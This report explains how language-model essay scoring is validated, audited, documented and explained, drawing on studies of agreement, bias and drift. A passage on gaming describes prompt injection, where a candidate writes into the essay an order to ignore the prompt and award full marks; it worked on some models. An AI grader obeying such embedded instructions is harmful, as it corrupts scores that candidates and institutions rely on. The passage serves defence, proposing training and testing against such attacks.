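The formula also helps to explain why shrinkage is common. Its last term disappears when the engine's spread equals the true spread multiplied by the correlation, r. If r is below 1, PRMSE is therefore highest when the engine's scores are somewhat more bunched than the true scores. Training an engine to minimise squared error also bunches its scores, because when the evidence in an essay is weak, a mark near the average is least likely to be far wrong.

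In this artificial case, the organisation could stretch the scores back or lower the boundary to 68. Real engines also make errors that differ from essay to essay, and stretching the scores enlarges those errors.

### How far human markers agree

Human markers often disagree by enough to change a grade. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older British research in which the correlation between first and second markers of psychology degree work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. When pairs of examiners marked university exam answers blind, the correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

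In Estonia's school-leaving exam, two experts mark each essay blind, and a third marks it if their marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* that 5.5% of 7,220 essays went to a third marker in 2023, and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024.

Agreement also depends on who does the marking. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a computer vision exam in which two people marked each of 570 students' code. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, and the average for each pair of markers ranged from 0.85 to 3.55. Markers do not fully agree with themselves either. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which AI sometimes agreed with professors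 almost as well as the professors agreed with their own earlier marks. Eric Posner, one of the professors who ran it, thinks each exam has a range of reasonable grades rather than a single objective one.

Errors in human marking limit any engine's measured agreement with markers. In the earlier example, two markers correlate at 0.75. An engine that produced everyone's true score would correlate with a single marker at only 0.87, the square root of 0.75, and its QWK would be about 0.86. The two markers' QWK with each other would be 0.75. Researchers often use the QWK between markers as the ceiling for an engine, but *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that it can underestimate the true ceiling. In this example, an engine with a QWK of 0.78 would appear to have passed the ceiling when it could still improve.

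A claim that an engine beats human markers also depends on how the researchers measure human error. There are at least three ways to do this for the computer vision exam, where the engine's error is its distance from the average of the two human marks:

| Standard of comparison | Error in marks out of 35 |
|---|---|
| The gap between the two human markers | 2.6 |
| The expected distance of an equally good third marker from their average | about 2.3 |
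| Each marker's distance from an average that includes their own mark | 1.3 |

The middle figure depends on the assumption that markers' errors are independent, similar in size and roughly bell-shaped in distribution. It is the fairest standard because neither the engine nor a third marker contributed to the average. Habibullah and colleagues mainly use the first standard and acknowledge that it favours the engine. Karjus and colleagues use the third, which favours the humans. An engine with an error of 2 marks would therefore be rated more accurate than the human markers in Habibullah and colleagues' study, but less accurate in Karjus and colleagues' study.

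High agreement between human markers doesn't prove that their marks are right, since two markers who both overvalue long essays will agree closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the US assessment centre NCIEA, argues more generally that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of marking error.

### The 2012 thresholds and what replaced them

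The best-known thresholds come from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xi and Breyer. (A different Williamson wrote Ofqual's working paper.) As *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) summarises them, QWK between engine and human should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15. The 0.70 threshold is based on the squared correlation, because an engine with a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in human marks (0.7² = 0.49).

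These numbers are still in use. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (October 2026) describes a QWK above 0.70 as generally acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong. The engine in the three-band example has a QWK of 0.80, so it passes unless two human markers would have reached more than 0.90 on the same essays.

ETS now says that there is generally no single acceptable threshold. Its guidance, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), argues that the threshold depends on the test's design, the construct, the use of the scores and the harm that errors could do. The length of the scale also matters, since shorter scales tend to give lower QWKs and higher exact agreement.

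An experiment by Casabianca and colleagues supports this. They took one writing question from an English test for schoolchildren, distorted the engine's scores on it in various ways, and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. In a shortened version of the test, spreading the scores out gave a PRMSE of 0.68 and left 98.7% of pupils at the level that human marking gave them. Raising everyone's score gave almost the same PRMSE, 0.66, but left only 92.2% at that level. The harm also depended on how much the question counted. When the researchers added enough noise to cut PRMSE to 0.46, 90.0% of pupils kept their level in the short test and 96.8% in the full one.

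McCaffrey and colleagues consider a PRMSE below 0.70 very limited evidence that the engine measures the skill, though they allow exceptions when little depends on the score. Above 0.95, they consider the engine's scores interchangeable with human marks for most purposes. The shrinking engine, with a PRMSE of 0.96, shows that these purposes may not include applying a fixed grade boundary.

Between these limits, the organisation must consider how much its case for the engine rests on agreement with humans, how it will use the scores and how much damage errors could do. McCaffrey and colleagues work through two cases. For a high-stakes writing test with only two tasks, they consider 0.75 sufficient, because the engine uses well-studied features of writing and a human mark makes up half of each score. For a test with limited consequences and many questions, they choose 0.80 for a related measure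 that is unaffected by the scores' mean and spread. That engine is opaque and marks without a human, so agreement with humans is the main evidence that it measures the right thing. With high stakes and fewer tasks, they would raise the threshold to 0.90 or even 0.95.

Understanding how an engine works can therefore justify a lower threshold, but 0.75 is not demanding, because it allows a typical error half as large as the standard deviation of candidates' true scores. The guidance also advises all parties to agree on the thresholds before they see the results, so that nobody chooses one that the engine has already passed.

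### What recent studies found

Four studies from 2026 had language models mark real students' work. Corsi and colleagues' paper, published in October, comes from OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge. The newest study, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, November 2026), used Anthropic's coding agent to mark handwritten exams at a Saudi university.

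| Study | Work and human marks | Models | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, with one moderated mark each | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Best QWK 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan |
| Karjus and colleagues | 1,545 essays from Estonian trial exams, with two markers each | Five GPT and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025 | Average error of 2.7 to 4.2 marks out of 27 in year 9, and 3.4 to 5.0 in year 12 |
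| Habibullah and colleagues | Two computer science exams taken by 570 and 1,038 students, with two markers each | 24 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | Best average error on the first exam 1.64 marks out of 35 |
| AlGhamdi | 20 exam papers in computer graphics, with one marker | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | Correlation 0.97, average error 0.85 marks out of 20 |

The computer science result is the strongest evidence that a model can match a human marker. Gemini 3 Flash's error of 1.64 is well below even the fairer standard of about 2.3. When Habibullah and colleagues treated each model as a third marker on the computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash did better than a human, GPT-5.5 did about as well and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

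AlGhamdi's correlation of 0.97 is higher but is weaker evidence of reliability, because AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human marker. The study therefore can't show whether another expert would have agreed. The exam also included multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark consistently. The correlation doesn't reflect Claude Code's generous bias, which averaged 0.68 marks, enough to pass a student who was half a mark below the pass mark. Claude Code sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the answer showed no real understanding, misread which option a student had chosen after a correction, or looked at the wrong part of a drawing. When it marked 15 other papers twice, a week apart, the two sets of scores agreed closely (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

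The OpRaise results are much weaker. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the project's first report in May 2026, said that the models gave the same degree class as human markers to 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of those from Nottingham and 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. In the October paper, the best models' average errors were about five marks out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham. But Nottingham's marks had a standard deviation of only 7. If they followed a bell curve, giving every essay the average mark would produce an average error of about 5.6, only slightly worse than the best model's 5.1.

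The main cause was shrinkage, which was far more severe than the 20% in the earlier example. When human markers scored two assignments ten marks apart, the models scored them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. Averaged across the three models, scores for first-class work were about 12 marks lower than the human marks, and scores for work below 50 were about 12 marks higher.

Human error could explain part of this, but is unlikely to explain most of it. Some very high marks are partly luck, and a perfect engine would score that work nearer the average. But even if human markers correlated at only 0.47, the lowest figure in the published range, a perfect engine would still preserve 4.7 of every ten marks separating that work from the average.

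Corsi and colleagues tried to correct Claude's scores. Adding 3.9 marks to each score cut the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the scores to match the spread of the human markers' scores raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 because it magnified the errors on individual essays. An organisation that compared the two versions by QWK alone would have chosen the one with the larger average error.

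### Why the results differ so much

AlGhamdi cites a 2025 review by Emirtekin of 49 studies, in which QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Some of this variation comes from the task. Code either works or has identifiable faults, and the computer science prompts included a model solution and a breakdown of the marks, whereas essays have no such model answer.

Dividing the judgement into narrow criteria may help. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), people and 15 open models scored 631 German answers in economics and medicine on 103 separate criteria. Replacing one human with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement between markers on 91 of the criteria. But the researchers chose from 523 prompt configurations, and the best of so many probably did well partly by luck, so an organisation should test its chosen combination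 on new answers.

A small change in the task or the candidates can also shift the results. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 gave year 9 pupils 1.7 marks too many on average and year 12 pupils 4.7 too many. The two mark schemes had the same structure, but the older pupils had to meet higher expectations. Telling the model to be less lenient only reduced the year 12 excess to 4.3 marks.

Habibullah and colleagues added a preamble to the prompt telling the model to be a harsh marker, award the minimum defensible score and "never give partial credit" for code that did not run. On the computer vision exam, this made 14 of 17 open models err by eight marks or more on average, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5 was less affected, but its error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, well above the gap between human markers. On the second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble improved seven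 of the open models because they had been too generous without it. A teacher who tested the preamble only on the second exam might therefore conclude that it improves marking in general.

More detailed instructions do not always help. In the OpRaise study, giving the models the university's full mark scheme increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and made little difference to the other two. An explicit warning against bunching marks in the middle did not improve any of the three models.

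**Institutions.** In May, the OpRaise researchers suspected that results varied between universities because some had a wider range of grades. Their October analysis found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even on work in the same degree class, the models' marks matched the human marks less closely at Manchester Metropolitan. The assignments, the students' writing or the human marking could be responsible. The study had only one final mark for each assignment, so it cannot show whether the models were worse there or the human marks were less consistent.

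The best model for one exam may be a poor choice for another. Across the 17 open models that Habibullah and colleagues ran on both exams, performance on one was unrelated to performance on the other. This supports Williamson's conclusion for Ofqual that evidence must be specific to the qualification, its candidates and its types of question. An organisation can't rely on a supplier's figures from another test, and it should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

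Training on local marks can make an engine more dependable. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams. All five then did at least as well as a human marker, and harsh preambles changed their average error by no more than about 0.3 marks.

### Groups of candidates and writing style

An engine can pass every overall test while marking one group too low. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 10, and the engine gives one group, a tenth of the candidates, three marks too few and everyone else a third of a mark too many. The mean difference between engine and human marks is then 0 overall but −0.30 standard deviations for the smaller group. McCaffrey and colleagues report that testing organisations commonly set the limit for each group at 0.10 or 0.15.

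Small samples make this hard to check. If the gap between the engine's score and the human mark typically varies by seven marks between candidates, a sample of 100 candidates from one group gives a margin of error of about ±0.14. That is too wide to show whether the engine meets a limit of 0.10. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 750 candidates.

The check also depends on the human marks being fair to each group. If markers undervalue the work of second-language writers and the engine has learned to do the same, the difference will be close to zero. McCaffrey and colleagues describe a newer method that compares candidates from different groups who have the same true score. This does not solve the problem, because the true score is itself an average of human marks. The organisation needs other evidence, such as pairs of responses that differ only in style.

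Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, created such pairs by writing correct answers to 60 questions and then rewording each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to judge only the content and not to penalise style. On essay questions, Llama still took off 1.9 points out of 10 for informal language and 1.4 for non-native phrasing, while Qwen took off 1.2 and 0.9. The models applied little or no penalty in mathematics and programming. The study included only 20 essay questions, and both models date from 2024, so the size of the penalty may not apply to current models.

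The OpRaise study suggests that newer models still respond to style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' averaged marks to 20. However, averaging three models removes some random error, which makes such relationships easier to detect, and the difference between human and model marks was not found at Nottingham. The correlations also cannot show that a feature caused a higher mark, which explanation methods are needed to investigate.

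Whether a penalty for style is an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. Faulty grammar should lose marks in an English test but not in a history exam that promises to assess only historical understanding.

### Errors that repeat across candidates

Human markers and an engine may have the same average error but pose different risks. Suppose 200 people share 100,000 essays equally. If one of them is biased against informal writing, this affects the informal essays among the 500 that person marks, whereas an engine with the same bias would affect informal essays throughout the 100,000.

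Repeated errors also add up within one candidate's exam. If ten different people each mark one of ten answers, with a typical error of one mark and independent errors, some errors cancel out and the typical error in the total is about 3.2 marks, the square root of ten. If an engine makes the same one-mark error on every answer because of the candidate's style, the total is wrong by ten marks. McCaffrey and colleagues expect human errors to be unrelated to other characteristics of the candidate but do not assume this of an engine, so they see the minimum standard for human markers as the least an engine should meet.

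Checking one model's marks against another's is a weak safeguard. In the OpRaise study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Averaging their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. Rescoring with the same model helps even less with this kind of error, since each model gave almost the same marks again.

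Some repeated errors do little harm. If the engine gives everyone two extra marks, an exam board that sets grade boundaries after marking can raise those boundaries by two. This is not possible in a language test with a fixed pass mark, and changing the boundaries cannot correct an error that affects only some candidates.

An engine's repeated errors are easier to find than one marker's quirks. A few hundred well-chosen essays may reveal that an engine penalises informal writing, and the organisation can then change the engine and rescore everyone. The organisation would need a separate sample of one marker's work to find the same fault in that person among 200 markers. In either case, the people who provide the reference marks should mark blind.

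## Deciding what to record and disclose

If an organisation discovers that its engine penalises informal writing, it can correct the engine and rescore everyone affected. To do this, it must have kept the responses and recorded which version of the engine scored each one. Transparency therefore depends on the records an organisation keeps for itself. The organisation decides separately what to disclose and to whom.

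### A record for each score

A score's record should contain enough for someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct how the score was produced. It should start with the response, both as the candidate submitted it and as the engine received it. The two can differ because other software may first transcribe speech, read handwriting from a scan or clean up the text. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (2022), from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), treat such cleaning as a normal stage of automated scoring, but say that correcting spelling is appropriate only if the task doesn't assess it. A reviewer who sees only the engine's copy could confirm an essay's low score without knowing that its last paragraph was lost before scoring.

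The record also identifies the versions of the engine, prompt and rubric, and settings such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's output. A low temperature doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same score. When Casabianca and colleagues set it to zero, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent but GPT-4 was not. The organisation therefore has to store the raw output at the time of scoring. It should store the final score separately, because the software that extracts, rounds or rescales the number can also introduce errors.

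Many engines report a confidence figure, but Williamson warns that it may not reflect real accuracy. An organisation that records the figure can later check whether it does. About 90% of scores with a stated confidence of 90% should match the reference marks.

If a person changes the score, the record needs to include the old and new scores, who changed it, whether they had already seen the engine's score, and why they changed it. "Engine missed the conclusion" is a more useful reason than "professional judgement" because it identifies the engine's error, so the organisation can count similar cases. The record should also show when a reviewer kept the score. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a person confirmed an unchanged score or never looked at it.

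These records contain personal data, so the organisation shouldn't keep them forever. But it needs them until the last possible appeal, which may come after the six months for which the EU's AI Act requires it to keep logs.

### Documents about the whole system

Other information, such as a description of the training data, is the same for every candidate. This description should cover who wrote the responses, who marked them and how well the markers agreed. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), which sets out ETS's principles for AI, gives the example of a system trained mostly on data from suburban middle-class students. The system might work less well in poorer urban schools, and an outsider could not anticipate this without knowing which students the data came from.

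Validation results should be given separately for each task and group, since an average can conceal one bad task. McCaffrey and colleagues describe a test with five essay questions and a separate scoring model for each. The models' PRMSE values were 0.28, 0.59, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.82, which average 0.61. The question with the lowest value also produced a difference of 0.145 standard deviations between engine and human scores for one racial or ethnic group. Reviewers found the question's wording potentially troublesome, and the test's managers decided not to count it towards reported scores.

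The organisation also needs a list of the engine's known failures and of situations in which nobody should use it. Typical entries are off-topic answers, answers in another language, and handwritten exams in which the engine misreads a crossed-out choice. Finally, a change log records every change to the model, prompt, rubric or surrounding software, with the date, the reason and the results of the tests that followed.

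### What each audience needs

Williamson observes that the right amount of transparency may differ between the people who design a system, operate it, regulate it and make decisions with it. A single document for everyone would be too technical for candidates and too vague for auditors, who check the scoring system as a whole.

| Audience | What they are trying to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
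| Candidate | Whether to accept the result or challenge it | The rubric, which answers the engine scores, when a person steps in, the score for each criterion, and how to appeal |
| Reviewer | Whether one score is right | The response as submitted, the rubric, marked examples, and a list of the engine's known failures |
| Auditor | Whether the system works for every task and group | Validation data, the change log, a random sample of score records, and the ability to run the engine on responses they choose |
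| Regulator | Whether the organisation meets its obligations | The audit results, reports of serious errors, the name of the person responsible, and access to any record on request |
| Public, including universities and employers that rely on the scores | Whether the results deserve trust | A plain description of the scoring, a technical report, and an account of past errors and corrections |

The reviewer's row leaves out the engine's score because seeing it first can influence the reviewer's judgement. The organisation can reveal the score after the reviewer has chosen a mark.

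Publishing the source code or weights would help few of these people. A candidate could not use the billions of numbers in the weights, and the code would not help a reviewer judge an essay. Even an auditor would learn more by submitting pairs of essays that differ only in style and comparing the scores. An organisation that pays to use a provider's model usually does not have the weights to publish.

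Feature-based engines are an exception, because an expert can see what counts towards the score from a list of the features and their weights. A stored copy of a neural network can also be valuable if an auditor holds it in confidence, because the auditor could rerun a disputed score after the vendor had withdrawn that version.

### When the engine changes during an exam season

Suppose a language test runs throughout June, and on 10 June the vendor replaces the scoring model without telling the test provider. Candidates who write equally good essays on 9 and 11 June may get different scores. This is unfair even if the new model is more accurate, because the candidates are competing for the same university places.

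If the average score falls from 4.1 to 3.9, the AI may have started scoring differently, or the candidates may be weaker. To find out which, the provider can rescore a fixed set of old responses at regular intervals. Testing organisations already do this with human markers and call it trend scoring, and Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for language models. If the average for the fixed set also drops by 0.2, the scoring must have changed, since the responses are the same. If it stays the same, the provider should look at the new candidates or the new questions.

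A few hundred responses are enough to detect a shift of this size. If the change in score typically varies by 0.7 points from one response to another, a set of 300 gives a margin of error of about ±0.08 points. The provider should rescore the set several times before the season to learn how much the scores vary without any update. The set should include responses from every group of candidates and some unusual responses, because an update could change how the engine scores off-topic essays without affecting ordinary ones. The vendor should not have the set, because it could end up in the training data.

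Two scoring engines can agree with human markers about equally well on average and still give many candidates different scores. Casabianca and colleagues had GPT-4 score 246 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, that e-rater had already scored from 1 to 5. Agreement with human markers was similar, with a QWK of 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for e-rater, but the two engines gave the same score to only half of the essays. GPT-4's score was lower for 41.5% and higher for 8.5%. Switching engines would therefore have changed half of the candidates' scores on this task. Before switching, a provider should compare scores essay by essay and count how many cross the pass mark.

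Most updates are smaller than a switch between two unrelated engines. In an upgrade that McCaffrey and colleagues describe, scores from the old and new versions correlated at 0.992, and the share of responses at each score hardly changed. The new version also predicted true scores better, with a proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 0.76 instead of 0.66. A provider cannot know how much an update changes scores until it compares the two versions, and McCaffrey and colleagues advise repeating the comparison for each group of candidates.

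It is better to prevent the change by freezing the version for the season. The freeze has to include the prompt, the rubric and any software that prepares the response or converts the output. Vendors that offer models over the internet often provide numbered versions, but they also set dates for withdrawing them. The withdrawal date should fall after the last exam and the last appeal. Casabianca and colleagues consider such services unsuitable where scores must stay consistent over the long term. An organisation has more control when it runs the model on its own computers, though Casabianca and colleagues still recommend continued monitoring.

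If the fixed set reveals a change halfway through June, the provider can use the version number in each record to identify the affected candidates. If the old version still exists, the provider can return to it and rescore everyone assessed since 10 June. Otherwise it has to rescore the earlier candidates with the new version. Without version numbers, it would have to guess when the change happened or rescore everybody.

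### What professional guidance asks for

Most professional guidance concerns documents about the system. McCaffrey and colleagues, writing for ETS, recommend a version number for every software change and a written monitoring plan. They also recommend publishing a readable description for the public that lists the features, the type of model and the training method, and a technical report for specialists.

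The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* are more explicit about individual scores, recommending that a scoring system be able to supply data showing how it arrived at the score for a given response. They also call for documentation that suits both technical and non-technical readers. According to ATP, a July 2025 edition adds guidance on generative AI. In separate principles, ATP discourages organisations from using AI without the documentation needed for outside audits and later monitoring.

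Duolingo, whose online English test universities use for admissions, has written standards for its own use of AI. In *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards*, Burstein (2025) pays unusual attention to the people involved. Duolingo aims to document the qualifications of the experts who supervise its AI, the demographic make-up of those who mark or review, and the risk that they will favour the system's output. It also aims to explain on its website how it uses AI and candidates' data. Its accountability goals do not include a record for each score. *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), a 49-page technical manual that the company updates regularly, gives specialists evidence on validity, reliability and fairness.

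Casabianca and colleagues want all the usual evidence for a language model and several additions:

- the reasons for choosing the model, preferably with results from trials of several models
- the prompts that the organisation tried, any marked examples it included, and its decisions about fine-tuning
- studies of how much the scores vary over time, and what this does to the reliability of reported results
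- experts' comparison of the model's written reasoning with their own, although that reasoning may not describe how the model reached the score
- a report on the data that the model's developer trained it on, and on the model's results in established fairness tests

An organisation can produce most of this documentation itself, but only the developer knows what data the model was originally trained on. Prompted models therefore need more documentation than older engines, even though the organisation controls less of the information. If the developer refuses to supply it, the organisation should record what is missing and rely more on its own tests of scoring across groups and writing styles.

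None of this guidance is binding. McCaffrey and colleagues warn against treating their guidance as a checklist, and Burstein's standards include a disclaimer that Duolingo's internal processes may differ from them at any time. A buyer who wants version numbers, raw outputs and notice of updates should require them in the contract, because a vendor has little reason to agree to provide them after the sale.

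### Trade secrets and gaming

Vendors object that disclosure would let competitors copy their work. This concern is reasonable for training data, weights and carefully developed prompts, which are expensive to produce, but much weaker for the information that candidates and the public need. A competitor could learn almost nothing about how to build the engine from each group's error rate, the dates of updates or the rules for appeals. For automatically scored multiple-choice and similar questions, the international guidelines recommend publishing policies on rescoring and challenges, and including them in the agreement with candidates as far as this does not reveal proprietary information.

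ETS's own practice is also an argument against strict secrecy, since it published e-rater's features and a table of weights for some models while using the engine commercially.

An auditor can deal with much of what remains by inspecting the prompt and testing the engine under a confidentiality agreement, then publishing the findings without the prompt. The public then has to trust the auditor, so the vendor should not choose the auditor or edit the report. If a vendor refuses even confidential access, the organisation would have to vouch for something it cannot check. For a high-stakes test, that is a good reason to buy from someone else.

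Gaming is the harder objection to disclosure. If candidates learned that an engine rewards length, they could pad their essays and score higher without writing any better. Williamson lists gaming among the possible harms of AI marking. But padding works because the engine rewards something other than the skill it is meant to measure, and secrecy doesn't fix that fault. Coaching companies can discover it by submitting many essays to a practice version, so secrecy may mainly disadvantage candidates who can't afford coaching.

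Secrecy also leads candidates to invent rules about how they are scored. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which students wrongly believed that an automatic grader looked only for keywords. Such beliefs often led to poor answers.

Some attacks require no knowledge of the scoring rules. In prompt injection, a candidate writes an instruction to the engine into the essay, such as an order to ignore the prompt and award full marks. When Casabianca and colleagues tried this, it worked on some language models but not on others. They suggest training the engine on such responses with a score of 0, then testing whether it handles them correctly.

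The organisation can publish the rubric and the qualities that the engine assesses, since a candidate who improves those qualities deserves a higher score. It can also announce that it checks for manipulation. It should share the exact thresholds and detection methods only with auditors, because knowing them would help people cheat without helping them write. Before publishing anything else, it could pay skilled writers to try using the information to raise the scores of bad essays. If they succeed, the organisation should repair the engine before using it for real results.

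### How disclosure affects candidates

Orgill and colleagues tested disclosure in a randomised trial on an introductory programming course at a US university. Students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded their explanations and gave feedback. The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was grading them. The 81 in the other group read that the researchers had tested the grader on real students' answers, that its accuracy was similar to that of human graders, and that it judged overall meaning and sometimes made mistakes. They took a quiz on this information, and each code question then showed them the grader's past accuracy and the number of answers used to calculate it.

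| Survey answer, from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree) | With disclosure | Without disclosure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I would like this grader to mark my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Disclosure raised students' opinion of the grader's accuracy but did not change their willingness to let it mark exams. The accuracy result is tentative. The researchers compared nine attitudes, and if disclosure affected none of them and the answers were unrelated, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance of at least one p-value this low. Students had also just read that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so some may have repeated that. Their answers did not improve measurably either, though the test of this had only five questions.

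The trial cannot show whether disclosure helps students match their trust to the grader's accuracy, because both groups used the same grader. A better test would vary the grader's accuracy and check whether students who received the figures trusted the worse grader less. The figures also need to be precise. The researchers aimed to test each grader on at least 20 answers, but with only 20, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The students were earning a little extra credit and were used to a course in which they could contest automatic grades, so candidates for a visa or a licence might react differently.

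Research on job interviews offers some evidence about gaming. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies, including two main experiments and a replication closer to real conditions. Interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did. Transparency about the algorithm reduced both to roughly the level found with human evaluation. This contradicts the simple prediction that disclosure encourages dishonesty. However, exaggerating one's experience in an interview is different from exploiting a known weakness in an essay engine, so the result does not remove the need to test for gaming.

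### A completed record

In this invented case, a candidate takes an English test for university admission. The engine scores the essay first, and a person marks it if the engine's confidence is below 0.70.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score number and task | 004817, writing task 2, 14 October 2026 |
| Response as submitted | 312 words, original file attached |
| Response as the engine received it | 241 words, ending in the middle of a sentence |
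| Engine | Fine-tuned open model on the organisation's own computers, version 3.2, frozen since 1 September |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt version 14, temperature 0 |
| Rubric | Version 5, scale of 1 to 6 |
| Raw output | "Score: 3. The essay has no conclusion." |
| Engine's score after conversion | 3 |
| Confidence | 0.58, below the threshold, so the essay went to a person |
| Latest check on the fixed set | 13 October, average change of 0.01 points, within the normal range |
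| Reviewer | Marker 117, qualified for this task, chose a mark before seeing the engine's score |
| Reviewer's mark | 5 |
| Final score | 5 |
| Reason for the change | The submitted essay has a conclusion, but the engine's copy lacks the last 71 words |
| Follow-up | Fault 62: the text-cleaning software dropped everything after an unusual character. The organisation repaired it on 15 October, found 38 other affected essays and rescored them |
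| Information for the candidate | Score of 5, a statement that an engine scored the essay first and a person decided the final score, the result for each criterion, and instructions for appealing |

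## Explaining why a response got its score

In the completed record, the reason given for the engine's score of 3 was that the essay had no conclusion. The submitted essay did have one, so anyone who read it had grounds to doubt the score without knowing how the engine worked. An explanation can describe how a score arose, and it can also give a reviewer a claim to check against the response, but a method that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

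The following invented answer to the question of whether schools should ban phones will show the difference:

> Schools should ban phones. Last year my class had to put phones in a box, and people talked more at lunch. Some parents say they need to reach us, but the office has a phone. So the ban is definately worth it.

The question is worth six marks: one for a clear position, up to two for evidence, up to two for dealing with an opposing view, and one for correct spelling. The engine gives the answer 3 marks. The reference mark is 4, because the answer earns one mark for its position, one for its single example, and two for raising and answering the parents' objection. The reviewer doesn't know the reference mark and has to decide whether 3 is right.

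### Reading the weights of a feature-based engine

Suppose a very simple engine uses three features:

score = 0.9 + 0.05 × words + 0.2 × linking words − 0.4 × spelling errors

The answer has 42 words, two linking words from the engine's list ("but" and "so") and one misspelling. Its score is therefore 0.9 + 2.1 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.0.

A reviewer can check every count and redo the sum. If the engine had received only the first two sentences, the reviewer could spot the fault from the count of 21 words. But the size of a contribution depends on the comparison. Length adds 2.1 points compared with an empty page but subtracts 0.9 compared with an average answer of 60 words. A reviewer needs to know which comparison the organisation uses, or the same weight could seem to be both a reward and a penalty.

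The weights also describe only the final step of scoring. ACT (2026), which runs a US college admission test, divides a scoring engine into four parts, which read the text, standardise it, extract its features and map those features onto human scores. A mistake in any of the first three parts means that the weights are applied to wrong values, even if the final calculation is correct.

This explanation is completely faithful, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the missing mark. The engine has no feature for answering an objection, so nothing in the sum points to the sentence about the office phone.

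### Estimating contributions with SHAP

Saliency methods estimate how much each part of the input moved a neural network's score, since the network has no short list of weights to read. SHAP, one of the best known, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the score, and averages each feature's change over every possible order.

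Suppose a network scores the phone answer 1.4 with neither the example about the box nor the reply to the parents, 2.4 with only the example, 1.6 with only the reply, and 3.0 with both.

| Order | Change from the example | Change from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Example first | 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0 | 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 |
| Reply first | 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 | 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1.2 | 0.4 |

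The starting score and the two SHAP values add up to the final score: 1.4 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.0. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a paper about detecting machine-written peer reviews, gives the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

SHAP value of j = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature j. f(S) is the score with only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software uses shortcuts or sampling.

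The software also has to construct a version of the answer without the feature. It might delete a sentence or fill in values from other candidates' answers, and this choice affects the result. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) applied a related method, integrated gradients, to essays, with an empty essay as the starting point. Each word received a share of the score, and the shares added up to the whole.

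A reviewer who sees the word "but" highlighted in the phone answer can't tell why it affected the score. The score may reflect the reply to the parents, or the network may give credit for "but" wherever it appears. Williamson warns that saliency methods can produce misleading explanations of marks.

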